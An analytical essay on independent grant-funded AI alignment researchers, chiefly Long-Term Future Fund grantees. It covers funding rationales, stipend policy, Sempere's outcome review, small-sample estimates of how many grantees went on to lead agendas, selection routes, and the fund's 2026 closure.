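# Independent grant-funded researchers as a path to leading AI alignment agendas

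## Why funders paid researchers outside any organization

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, including systems more capable than those people. AI companies, nonprofits and university groups do much of this research. Since about 2018, charitable funders have also paid individuals to do it alone, with small grants that typically last a few months to a year. Some of these people now head research groups or set directions that other researchers follow. Others took jobs on someone else's project, left the field, or have no public record of what they did next.

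From here on, "independent researcher" means someone who lives on a grant and does research on their own plan, with no employer or supervisor. The definition specifies "their own plan" because "independent" has two senses, which John Wentworth distinguished in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). The narrow sense is being self-employed, and the broader sense is having no template to follow, so that the researcher has to work out an agenda from scratch. Someone who lives on a grant while an established researcher mentors them through a project is independent only in the narrow sense.

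### What an individual grant pays for

Many of the grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which opened in 2017 and closed in 2026. It collected donations, and a small team of managers, often part-time, assessed applications and voted on them. Individual grants go to a person rather than an organization and usually cover 3 to 12 months of living costs and research expenses. The LTFF's *May 2021* grant report describes a typical one, $35,000 for Wentworth to test the natural abstraction hypothesis (roughly, the claim that very different learning systems end up with similar high-level concepts).

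Grant sizes varied a lot. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) includes two grants for developing a research agenda, one paying six times as much per month as the other. Nicholas Kees Dupuis got $120,000 for 12 months to look for ways of making language models useful in alignment research. Zhengbo Xiang got $30,000 for 18 months to work on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off.

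Some of the spread probably comes from how the fund set stipends. A fund manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work where they planned to live, and compared the request with 70% of that figure. If the two were far apart, the manager considered changing the amount, and was more willing to lower it than to raise it. The fund said it wanted to let people switch to this work without a huge sacrifice while discouraging applicants who only wanted the money. A reader asked why the fund used industry pay as the benchmark instead of academic pay. One reply was that a professor's compensation includes prestige and tenure, which the fund could not offer.

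Grantees also went without health insurance, office space, operations support, and the financial security of full-time employment, according to the same Long-Term Future Fund document. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager, thought self-employed people should earn about 20 to 40% more than employees to cover costs that an employer normally pays. If a stipend at 70% of industry pay had to cover those costs too, it would be worth about 50 to 58% of the industry salary.

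The grant also came without a manager or colleagues. Wentworth describes the researcher as deciding alone what to work on and how to be useful. Adam Gleave, an AI researcher who was then a fund manager, said that every grantee had to file a progress report on how they had spent the money, but that the fund looked at the research in detail only when someone applied for a renewal. He added that the fund lacked the capacity to engage more actively with its grantees.

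EA Funds, the grantmaking organization that housed the LTFF, put the fund's lifetime total at over 820 grants and just under $35 million, or about $43,000 per grant on average. That average is only a rough guide to what an individual received, because the total includes grants to organizations, such as $316,000 in 2022 for SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. The fund also paid for travel, PhD students, and work on forecasting and biological weapons. It therefore supported well under 820 independent alignment researchers.

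The grants were also concentrated in time. According to Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), the fund she had chaired made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020, and 263 worth about $9.1 million between March 2022 and March 2023. The fund made close to a third of all its grants to date in those twelve or so months. Most evidence about long-run outcomes comes from people who started at most about four and a half years ago, many of them more recently.

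### Heading a group and setting a direction

A research agenda is a stated set of problems, with a reason for working on them and a method. Leading one can mean heading a group and deciding what its researchers work on. It can also mean setting a direction that other people do sustained work on, whether or not they report to the person who set it. Citations and occasional follow-up posts don't count as sustained work.

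The 2023 grants include an example of each ambition. Jessica Rumbelow received $195,000 as a year of seed funding for a new organization in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 to continue her learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical approach to alignment, and her grant could succeed without her hiring anyone. It covered half of her stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, paid the other half.

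Heading a group and setting a direction that others work on are worth counting separately, because either can happen without the other. The head of a new group may have taken its agenda from someone else, and a researcher with no staff may have written the posts that others spend years building on. The evidence also differs in quality. A staff page usually shows whether someone heads a group, but deciding whether other people really work on someone's direction takes reading and judgement, and two careful readers could disagree. Adding the two counts together would also double-count people who did both.

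### A field without shared frames

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) funded individuals partly for practical reasons. Private donors cannot easily give money to a single researcher, and large funders were less active in small grants, according to the fund's *September 2020* (2020) grant report. Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund opened, according to its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. These gaps made the fund useful, but they don't explain why anyone should want researchers to work outside organizations. People around the fund gave quite different answers to that question.

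In Wentworth's view, having no employer was an advantage in itself because alignment was "preparadigmatic". He was borrowing from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used "paradigm" for the shared assumptions and methods by which scientists in a mature field judge what counts as a good problem. Wentworth thought alignment researchers lacked both the answers and the right frames for thinking about the problem, since it concerned technology that nobody had invented yet. Finding those frames was therefore a central part of the job. Someone who answered to nobody could look at the problem afresh, while people committed to the strategies of existing senior researchers and organizations were badly placed to do so.

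Wentworth warned that an independent alignment researcher would have to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames and strategy, both to get paid and to get useful engagement from others. Kuhn had described the same problem in optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the field from its foundations and addressed much of the resulting book to rival schools. A field in which everyone starts from scratch should produce many agendas, most with only one researcher, which directly affects who ends up leading them.

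The field's need for new frames doesn't show that independent researchers will supply them. Wentworth partly concedes this when he quotes another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, who observed that most people who set out in a direction "no one else has tried" end up in the most obvious one. Wentworth's remedy is to draw on knowledge that others in the field lack, which in his case includes systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. But then much of the originality comes from the researcher's background, and the absence of an employer only gives them room to use it. The argument's premise about technology that doesn't exist yet is also weaker for empirical research than it was in 2021, because researchers can now run experiments on capable AI models. It still has some force for conceptual research, which asks what the alignment problem is and how to frame it.

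Wentworth was also a grantee, so he was arguing for the kind of funding he lived on. Some of the people who approved the grants agreed with him, at least in part. Gleave reported that several of his fellow managers worried about perverse incentives in established organizations, especially academia, and were more willing than he was to fund independent work for that reason. Habryka's write-up of a $220,000 grant to Alexander Turner is stronger evidence. The grant was for a year of research, partly on shard theory, an account of how training shapes what an AI system comes to value. Habryka disagreed quite strongly with the direction of most of Turner's alignment work, but still thought the fund's grants to him were probably among its best in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach Habryka thought fruitless, and Habryka considered it more important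 to reward work that proved him partly wrong than work whose effects he already felt sure of. This reasoning fits a funder who doubts that the current frames are right. However, it comes from one manager writing about one grantee, and by then Turner had a track record that a newcomer would not have.

### A bridge until organizations can hire

In late 2020, Gleave wrote that interest in the field had grown enormously over the previous decade, but the organizations that could employ and train people had not kept up. He estimated that most AI safety organizations could grow by only 10 to 30% a year and still mentor their new staff properly. A larger pool of applicants would let them hire better people, but not many more. Grants, he reasoned, could support talented people while they waited for jobs, give them room to keep developing, and perhaps let some of them start their own organizations.

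He added that employers are cautious about hiring because firing people hurts morale and trial periods take up a supervisor's time. An applicant who might turn out either excellent or poor therefore often gets no offer. A grant for independent work gives that person something to show employers, and in effect moves the risk of a bad hire from the employer to the funder.

Gleave still had reservations about independent research. He thought it was hard for people to do great work alone, and before funding anyone for the long term, he wanted a compelling case that no organization would be a good home for them. In a Q&A held by the Long-Term Future Fund in December 2020, he discussed "bridge" funding for people just short of the hiring bar. If organizations were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow faster than have a large share of the field work independently permanently. Bergal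 was more enthusiastic. When a participant argued that entry-level jobs were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence about ability, she agreed and said this was one reason she was excited about independent work.

Another reply in that session challenged the assumption that people need an organization to train them. It argued that the founders of the existing AI safety organizations had no AI safety mentors themselves, and that independent researchers in 2020 had more support than those founders ever did. This shows that people can succeed without such training, but it is weak evidence of how likely they are to succeed, because the founders are well known and hardly anyone can name the people who worked alone at the same time and got nowhere.

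*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) provides a rough check on Gleave's numbers. It counted technical AI safety organizations and their full-time-equivalent staff from 2010 to 2025 and fitted exponential curves to both. Staff grew by 21% a year, in the middle of Gleave's range, but the number of organizations grew by 24% a year, so the average organization did not grow. The older organizations may well have grown, since new ones are small and pull the average down. The fit also smooths over a slow decade before 2020. Still, the new jobs seem to have come in large part from new organizations. If so, Gleave gave too little weight to the possibility, which he mentioned almost in passing, that some grantees would become founders.

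He also forecast, as a median guess, that organizations would outgrow the supply of new people within 3 to 7 years (late 2023 to late 2027), and that the fund's share of individual grants would then fall. The early evidence went against him. Applications to the LTFF rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to about 90 a month in early 2023, far faster than staff growth of 21% a year, though the applications covered more than alignment research, and more money in the field would have attracted some of them anyway. In 2026, when EA Funds announced the Transformative AI Fund, which took over much of the LTFF's niche, it wrote that the field had plenty of infrastructure for developing people but not enough organizations to employ them, and that good founders were hard to find. EA Funds had a reason to describe the problem this way, since it was raising money for a fund meant to start new organizations,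 but its description fits the growth figures.

### One career, two verdicts

Wentworth sees independent research as something a person might do for a whole career, while Gleave sees it mostly as a stopgap, so what counts as success differs between the two views.

If a grantee spends a year on her own research, publishes two decent papers, and then joins an AI company to work on a senior colleague's agenda, the grant has served its purpose by Gleave's reasoning. By Wentworth's, the field has lost one of the few people who were free to question its assumptions, and an existing agenda has gained another researcher. If a grantee instead lives on renewed grants for six years, employs nobody, and develops a framework that a handful of other researchers build on, that is close to the best outcome Wentworth's argument allows. Gleave would presumably be glad of the work but would want to know why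 no organization had proved a better place to do it. The only result that clearly satisfies both is a grantee founding a group around her own agenda, which is also the most demanding of the three.

The fund never settled on one of these standards, and its renewal policy combined them. Gleave told the 2020 session that the LTFF would renew a grant if the person had made strong progress and if working independently was still the best option for them. A grantee whose research had gone well could therefore still be denied renewal if an organization now wanted to hire them.

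## How often grantees went on to lead

No published study seems to have measured how many independent alignment researchers went on to lead an agenda. The LTFF was best placed to measure this, since it knew everyone it had paid. But its 2026 announcement, *Closing the LTFF*, gives the managers' reasons for stepping back and no figures on what became of the grantees. EA Funds gave no outcome rate either when it launched the successor fund. An LTFF representative once said on an online forum that the fund was working on retrospective evaluations with outside groups, especially of upskilling grants (which pay for learning rather than research), but none seems to have appeared.

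Figures on fellowship alumni don't measure how often independent grantees went on to lead, because fellows worked within a programme. This applies to MATS's surveys of its own alumni, who had mentors, and to *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which analyses more than 600 people who went through fellowships such as MATS. The latter also covers only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and deciding whether someone "works in AI safety" was partly subjective.

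An informal check looked at a more relevant group, people who had received early-career grants from the LTFF. A commenter in an online discussion described spending about 20 minutes looking up about 18 of them. At least 14 were doing work clearly relevant to AI safety or related causes, and the commenter couldn't quickly work out what the other four were doing. The comment doesn't explain how the 18 were chosen. If they were a fair sample, most early-career grantees stayed in or near the field. But the check doesn't show how many went on to lead, because it would count a junior employee on someone else's project the same as the head of a group.

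### Sempere's review of the early rounds

The nearest thing to a systematic study is from 2021, when Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed the grants that the LTFF made in November 2018 and April 2019. A new team of managers had recently taken over and moved the fund from established organizations towards smaller, more speculative projects. By the time of the review, every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere sorted 23 grants by how they had turned out:

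| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

He deliberately kept his method quick, running a brief search for each grantee on Google and on two forums where many of them post, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and judging the grant on what he found. He mostly did not contact the grantees, partly to keep the cost down and partly to see how far public information would go. He also kept the grant-by-grant verdicts private, apart from two examples, because they were fairly speculative and a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk and failed.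 As a result, outsiders can't check the sorting or pick out the alignment researchers from everyone else.

Sempere described the result as "a 30 to 40% success rate", but his own table gives a higher one. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did as well as expected or better, or 11 of 17 (65%) without the six grants he knew little about. He doesn't explain the lower figure, so the counts in the table are safer to quote. He may have meant the share of the money that went to the 11 successful grants, about 41%, or the share of the 17 grants he could judge that beat expectations, which was six, or 35%.

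The success rate across all 28 grants is 39% if the six obscure grants and the five Sempere excluded all failed, and 79% if all eleven succeeded, a much wider range than 48% to 65%. The obscure grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000 for the rest, so they account for more than a third of the money but only a quarter of the grants. Sempere at first leaned towards treating a lack of public information as a sign of failure. He changed his mind after following up on some of these grants and learning that a few had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find, or hard for an outsider to assess.

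Sempere found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. Someone who had read the private version agreed, and added that prestige alone was less predictive than a record of useful work. Sempere thought this suggested a model in which people pursue a direction for free, show they can do it, and get paid for it later. A selection effect would explain the pattern at least as well as grants making people productive would.

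In reply to a reader's question, he added that individuals had done better than organizations, though there were few organizations to compare them with. Most individuals with a research direction had done visibly well, and those who hadn't done well seemed to have had less well-defined plans. He noted that he might be judging those plans vague because he knew they had failed. He had read the fund's published write-ups but not the applications, so he had no description of the plans that was free of this problem.

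Sempere found the success rate a little disappointing, but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk for a funder that expects most of its impact to come from a few big successes. One of his readers had the opposite first reaction, that so many successes meant the fund was being too cautious. Both views are reasonable because the table doesn't show how large the successes were.

Sempere judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose in the fund's write-up or something similarly valuable, which is the main reason not to read his results as a leadership rate. Neither of his two public examples paid for research. One was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Sempere rated it more successful than expected because Miles's average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. The other grant kept a community centre in Moscow open, and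 he rated it as successful as expected.

Even among researchers, the categories would not show who went on to lead. Someone who spent a grant studying machine learning and then took a junior job would count as a success. A grantee who started an agenda that dozens of people now work on could rank no higher than "more successful than expected", the same rating as one who wrote a slightly better paper than the fund had hoped for.

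### Nine people from 2019

Measuring how often grantees went on to lead requires a list of everyone who started, including those who never became known. The LTFF's 2019 reports suit this because the fund still routinely named its grantees, and seven years is long enough for a career to take shape. *April 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) lists 21 grants, and the third-quarter report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) lists 13. The April round is also one of the two that Sempere reviewed.

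Nine of these 34 grants funded independent alignment research, five from April and four from the third quarter. A grant counts if it paid one person for research or study in technical alignment, including conceptual work, that they were not doing as an employee. The nine grants totaled $213,000, about a sixth of the money in the two rounds. The other 25 grants paid for things like forecasting platforms, a biosecurity summit, fiction about existential risk and productivity coaching, and three of them went to established organizations.

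| | Research | Study | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No university or employer mentioned | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Enrolled at a university | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Only four of the nine were fully independent researchers. Three others had grants for study, so leading an agenda was at most a distant goal for them when they applied. The remaining two were doctoral students. One was Alexander Turner, then a third-year PhD student in computer science who lived on a teaching assistantship and wanted to spend more time on alignment. A strict definition of independence would exclude him because he was enrolled in a university degree programme. But he chose his own research problem, and the grant freed time he would otherwise have spent teaching. It therefore makes sense to report results separately for all nine and for the four who were fully independent.

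Two other grants are borderline. One paid for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy, which is not alignment research as defined here. The other paid for independent research with a collaborator, but the field isn't given in its one-line description. Including both would raise the total from nine to eleven.

### Who would count as a leader

Sorting the nine by what they do in 2026 takes a rule fixed in advance, since it is tempting to be generous to a familiar name. A workable one has five categories:

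- **Heads a group:** a staff page or similar public record names the person as the head of a research group with at least two other researchers, and the person decides what they work on.
- **Sets a direction:** at least two other people have each spent a year or more on a problem the person framed, and have published work that shows it.
- **Works on someone else's agenda:** the person does alignment research, but on problems that an employer, supervisor or senior colleague chose.
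- **Other work:** the person has a public career in something else.
- **No public trace:** a search of the person's name, professional profiles and publications turns up nothing from the past two years.

Anyone in either of the top two categories counts as a leader, and someone in both counts once. These thresholds are a judgement call. Requiring five other researchers instead of two would exclude most new groups, and accepting a single collaborator would include many ordinary research partnerships. It is simplest to record solo researchers who are still pursuing an agenda that nobody else has taken up separately, as active but not leading.

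No published source sorts the nine in this way, so any leadership rate quoted for these rounds would be a guess. Turner is the most obvious candidate for a leader. By early 2019 he had devised an approach to "impact measures", ways of stopping an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. He had also recently collaborated on the subject with DeepMind's AI safety team. His later grant for work that included shard theory is further evidence that he had his own research direction. Whether he meets the rule depends on how much sustained work others have done on either idea, which neither grant establishes.

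Some cases would be hard to sort even with full information. The Long-Term Future Fund's report on grants from May 2023 to March 2024 describes independent researchers who had used sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding interpretable features inside a language model. Anthropic later published quite similar work. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, believed that Anthropic had then hired some of the researchers the fund had supported in this area. Under the rule above, they count as working on an employer's agenda, even if they had reached much the same agenda on their own.

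A senior figure in AI safety who saw an early version of Zhang's notes strongly disagreed with the notes' description of this work. That person thought Anthropic's results were much more valuable, because only those results gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on the technique. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and said he lacked the expertise to settle it. Anyone classifying these grantees would have to take a side in that dispute before deciding who had set the direction.

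### How much nine careers could show

Suppose someone looked up all nine people and sorted them perfectly. The result would still be imprecise, because nine is a very small sample. A Wilson interval is a standard way of showing how imprecise. If a proportion $\hat p$ of $n$ people turn out to be leaders, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96$$

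The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable with samples this small. For one leader out of nine, it gives a range from minus 9% to 32%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson formula gives a range from 2% to 43%.

Here are the results for the first few possible counts, with intervals in brackets:

| Leaders found | Out of all nine | Out of the strict four |
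|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% (0 to 30%) | 0% (0 to 49%) |
| 1 | 11% (2 to 43%) | 25% (5 to 70%) |
| 2 | 22% (6 to 55%) | 50% (15 to 85%) |
| 3 | 33% (12 to 65%) | 75% (30 to 95%) |

If Turner turned out to be the only leader, the data would be consistent with anywhere from one in fifty to two in five grantees going on to lead. Finding no leaders would not rule out a rate of one in four. The strict group is even less informative, and it leaves out Turner, so its count could easily be zero in a cohort that did produce a leader.

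These intervals are probably too narrow. The formula treats the nine as independent draws from a larger population, but the fund usually had the manager most enthusiastic about a grant write it up, and only two managers wrote up these nine. Alex Zhu wrote six and Oliver Habryka wrote three. If Zhu had unusually good or bad judgement about conceptual research, that would affect most of the sample. *Closing the LTFF* attributes the fund's track record mostly to the judgement of particular people. If that is right, a leadership rate from 2019 depends heavily on two people's choices and is a weaker guide to what happens when another funder pays people to work alone.

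The choice of rounds matters too. Four more people meet the same rule for inclusion in the next round, which Habryka wrote up in full. One of them is Wentworth, who received $30,000 to build a theory of abstraction. If, for illustration, Turner and Wentworth are the only leaders among the 13, the rate is 15%, with an interval of 4 to 42%, which is hardly different from one in nine. But if someone added only Wentworth, because he is well known, the rate would be two in ten. Any list of successful grantees compiled from memory has this problem more severely, since the people who come to mind are the ones who succeeded.

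### What to do with people who cannot be traced

Sempere could find very little on about a quarter of his grants. If the same were true of the 2019 cohort, roughly two of the nine people would be untraceable. If two others were leaders, the rate would be 22% (two in nine) counting the untraced people as non-leaders, 29% (two in seven) excluding them, and 44% (four in nine) counting them as leaders.

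Counting untraced grantees as non-leaders is the best of these options. A lack of public traces is weak evidence that a grant produced nothing, as Sempere found when he followed up. But leading an agenda involves other people, who write papers, cite the leader's framing and appear on staff pages, so someone a careful search can't find is very unlikely to be leading one. Exceptions, such as people who have changed their names or who run teams inside companies that publish little, are probably too rare to justify dropping every untraced person. Doing so would raise the rate simply because some people had become harder to find.

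The untraced grantees make it much harder to estimate how many people left the field. They could be working in unrelated jobs, doing unpublished safety research, or studying. With two of the nine untraced, the share who left would be uncertain by 22 percentage points, even before allowing for the small sample. Private records might provide some of the missing information. The fund expected researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to assess the work of four of the nine, so someone may know how those grants went even if the grantees never published.

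Later cohorts are larger but harder to follow, because grantees can opt out of public reporting. The Long-Term Future Fund announced this option in its *July 2021* (2021) report. Bergal had pushed for the change, and in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* she still endorsed it because she thought it had brought the fund better opportunities. The fund paid out 141 grants between May 2023 and March 2024. Twenty-five grantees asked for anonymity in the public report for that period, and another 13 asked to be left out of it.

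Zhang wrote that he had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants. They were originally meant for sensitive personal circumstances or, less often, for confidential work on dangerous information, but he suspected that some grantees chose anonymity because having a public funder can be annoying. Omitting anonymous grantees could bias a count of grantees who became leaders in either direction. Someone who expects to fail has a reason to avoid publicity, but so does someone with good prospects at an employer that might dislike the association. The outcomes described in the fund's report are also weak evidence, because they come from a handful of grants that Zhang highlighted as interesting.

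The fund's busiest period, from March 2022 to March 2023, would be the most useful to study. If individual alignment grants made up the same share of its 263 grants as in the two 2019 rounds, there would be about 70 of them. If seven of 70 grantees became leaders, the rate would be 10%, with an interval of 5 to 19%, which is precise enough to help a funder or a prospective applicant. But those grants are still recent, so a count made now would miss anyone who takes longer to build a group. The count would also require the fund's own records, including those of grantees who opted out of public reports.

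EA Funds says that the successor fund will include private grants in the totals of its public reports, which it plans to publish quarterly at first, along with some assessment of impact. It expects most grants to have modest results or none, with an occasional very large success making up for the rest, but it does not estimate how often those successes should occur. The reports could eventually provide a figure if the fund keeps checking on grantees for years after their grants end.

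## Getting a grant, and whom the process selects

Fund managers picked everyone in these counts, so the share who went on to lead agendas depends partly on what the managers could see when they chose. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth said that each of his applications took about a day and that he usually heard back in about a month. The preparation before applying took far longer and produced most of what a manager could judge.

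### Groundwork and public writing

Wentworth told newcomers to read first, so they would know which strategies had already failed and could explain their own ideas in the field's terms. Some of this reading was closer to learning a community's culture than a science. He recommended the Sequences, a long set of essays on LessWrong. He didn't call them required, but warned that many people would be surprised to meet an alignment researcher who hadn't read them.

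The next step was to have a strategy. Wentworth thought the most common mistake was having no model of what was holding alignment back, or of how one's own work would help. He suggested answering two questions, adapted from ones the mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask his colleagues at Bell Labs: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? Wentworth guessed that a large majority of people who had clear answers to both got funded, though he added that there were other ways to get funding.

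Applicants then had to publish the strategy and the reasoning behind it. He advised putting examples before abstractions, because even technical readers skip dense mathematics. He also suggested messaging experienced researchers for feedback, since they ignore most posts that don't look promising.

By default, nobody pays for this stage. Wentworth went about a year between quitting his job and getting his first grant, and he guessed that someone with his background who knew the goal from the start would need a few months. Academics can sometimes do the groundwork on a university salary, but other people need savings or an upskilling grant. The LTFF's report on sixteen months of grants, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists a $96,000 grant for a year of upskilling in technical alignment research.

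The cost probably falls hardest on the people Wentworth most wanted to attract. He thought the field had drawn mostly on undergraduates, partly because they would work for very little, and had too few people with the broad technical knowledge that takes years to build up. People who have had time to build up that knowledge are also more likely to have children and a mortgage.

### Three routes to approval

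Wentworth also passed on a rough model of how approval worked, which he had from Habryka. Someone applying to do alignment research usually needed one of three things:

- an application that clearly showed they understood the problem and had a real strategy
- a reference from someone the fund managers knew and trusted
- work online that showed the same understanding

This is one manager's view, reported secondhand, and his colleagues may have judged applicants differently. The fund's written criteria were a little broader. Bergal and colleagues say applicants had to show they had the skills for the work, which they could do through past experience, credentials or a particularly remarkable application.

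Only the first route is open to someone unpublished and unknown in the field, and Habryka considered that route rare. Applicants tended to write as if for an academic funder or the general public, but he wished they would write as if emailing him about their plans. Selecting for this favours people who can state a plan plainly, and probably misses many academics, whose training in writing proposals discourages it.

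Plans that are hard to state plainly also do badly on this route. Habryka had engaged relatively little with the core of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, and he hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him simply. The fund supported her anyway, because he had good references for her work and her contributions to online discussions suggested to him that she understood the alignment problem deeply. It would presumably have rejected an equally good mathematician with the same agenda but no references or posts.

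Someone who has worked with the applicant may know things that no document will show a manager, such as how the applicant reacts when an idea fails and whether colleagues go to them for direction, which both matter for leading an agenda. But the managers had to already trust the person giving the reference, which in practice meant someone in the existing alignment community. Wentworth noted that writing online eventually creates such connections but takes a long time, especially outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

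Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 funding round, deliberately relied on the same networks. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, its organizers chose about five evaluators for their general reasoning ability and because their networks included applicants and their referees. Grantmakers also consider mentorship. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (2024) includes a caveat about one student's grant, that he might have less mentorship relevant to alignment than people extending their time in MATS. He got the grant, produced several publications and was accepted to four of the six PhD programmes he applied to.

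Relying on references can work against Wentworth's hope that independent researchers would question the assumptions of senior ones. If senior researchers supply the references, applicants whose ideas they consider misguided will struggle to get one. Habryka's support for Turner shows that a manager can correct for this, at least when the applicant has a track record.

Wentworth expected most newcomers to get in through their online writing. This route favours people who have the time and money for months of unpaid posting and who write fluent English in a style that LessWrong readers like. It misses people whose best work is confidential or published where the managers don't look. But it gives a manager something close to a sample of the research, which is valuable if Sempere was right that grantees who had already done similar work did better.

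Fluent writing is probably weaker evidence now than it was in 2021, because a language model can produce a plausible research plan in a minute. In *Lightcone Commons*, the launch post for a new funding platform, Habryka (2026) says evaluators will see a score on every application from Pangram, a detector of AI-written text.

None of the three routes tests whether someone can hire people, manage them or keep a group together. They are somewhat better at identifying people who could set a research direction, because others won't work on an agenda they can't understand, and someone whose post persuades a sceptical fund manager has shown some ability to explain one. Persuading other researchers to spend years on the idea is much harder.

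Evaluators also don't always need to find a plan convincing to take it seriously. In *Anima, Bicameral*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who runs a small-grants programme, discussed the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's proposal to build AI systems in ways that make them unlikely to be conscious. Alexander counted three skeletal plans for doing this, all facing immense obstacles. He took the proposal seriously mainly because Hoel was smart, hard-working and oddly sure that he could make something of it. Judging the person in this way may be a better guide to who will lead than judging the plan, but it leaves more room for the evaluator's taste.

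### More applicants and a higher bar

According to Bergal and colleagues, monthly applications to the LTFF rose from 35 in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023, averaging 69 in 2022. Half of all replies came within 29 days. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund's managers approved 37.4% of applications, or 50% excluding desk rejections (those made without a full assessment). These rates imply that they desk-rejected about a quarter of applications.

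These rates cover everything the fund supported, including small travel grants, and come mostly from before the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, when the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had reduced the money available. By the managers' own ratings, 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would have fallen short of the new bar. Removing the same share of approvals across the whole period would lower the rate from 37% to about 27%. By mid-2023 the managers had also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants that cleared the new bar, which would have left only about 16% of applicants with money straight away. The 27% and 16% estimates are rough, partly because the 37% already includes four months under the higher bar.

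Wentworth's advice was soon out of date. In 2021 he described a fund that complained of having too few good projects to support. In July 2023 the same fund had about $993,000 in reserve and was spending around $1 million a month.

Other programmes were at least as competitive. Lightspeed Grants received about 600 requests in 2023, worth around $150 million in total. One evaluator expected the round to pay out $5 million to $10 million, despite finding $15 million to $20 million of grants that would have met the bar used in earlier rounds at the LTFF and elsewhere. Alexander's own programme, which funds projects in many fields, supported 42 of 654 applicants, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for its Alignment Project and chose 60 grantees.

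More competition also changes who gets funded. Alexander told his rejected applicants that many of them had great ideas, and that he had turned some down because he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable. An evaluator in that position will tend to favour ideas that are quick to check and people they already know. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had wide discretion in evaluating grants, and a representative of the fund said that each manager decided whether to make even a rough numerical estimate of a grant's value.

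### Short grants and uncertain renewal

The most common grant length in the LTFF's list for October 2022 to April 2023 is six months. Half of the replies took longer than 29 days, so a cautious grantee would have applied again by the end of the fourth month, with about four months of work to show. This is a serious disadvantage for an agenda that takes a year to produce anything visible.

Grantees are in effect freelancers, so they have to handle their own taxes, health insurance and pension. A six-month grant of $30,000 works out to $60,000 a year, but with Habryka's allowance of 20 to 40% for such costs, that is comparable to an employee's salary of about $43,000 to $50,000. A recent graduate may accept this for a year more readily than someone supporting a family, who also has to plan for the year after.

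Some people won renewals for years. Wentworth received grants in 2019 and May 2021, then another $50,000 listed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* report. Turner received three grants of about $30,000 each between 2020 and 2022. In 2023 he shared a team grant of about $115,000, and the fund later approved his $220,000 grant. But these examples are easy to find because the renewals happened, while someone whose funding ended after six months stops appearing in the reports.

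Renewal also depended on things grantees couldn't control. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. Anyone who won a grant in mid-2022 and applied again in early 2023 faced a higher bar, however well their work had gone.

Grantees face a similar risk now. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He suspected that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's main donors, are heavily exposed to such a fall. One commenter quoted an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher, if anything.

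### Why the LTFF closed, and what replaced it

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. Its head, Caleb Parikh, wrote in the announcement that his own reasons were that other funders had set up large programmes for technical research and career changes, and that he and his colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable to them. He also doubted that full-time grantmakers gain deep knowledge of a field, because they spend so little time on research or on building organizations. The LTFF had mostly relied on people who did such work themselves and made grants on the side.

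Another of his reasons concerns independent researchers directly. The fund was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and Parikh wrote that grants to individuals, like grants to for-profit companies and for work close to policy, could be legally complex for CEA. Most of the fund's grants didn't have this problem, but a meaningful share of those he was most excited about did, and many of these took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk. Over time he found himself choosing what to consider based on CEA's constraints. He called this a reasonable trade for CEA, but he didn't want to make it himself. The successor fund also belongs to CEA, so how many individuals it can pay depends partly on whether CEA can simplify these grants, which Parikh understood it was trying to do.

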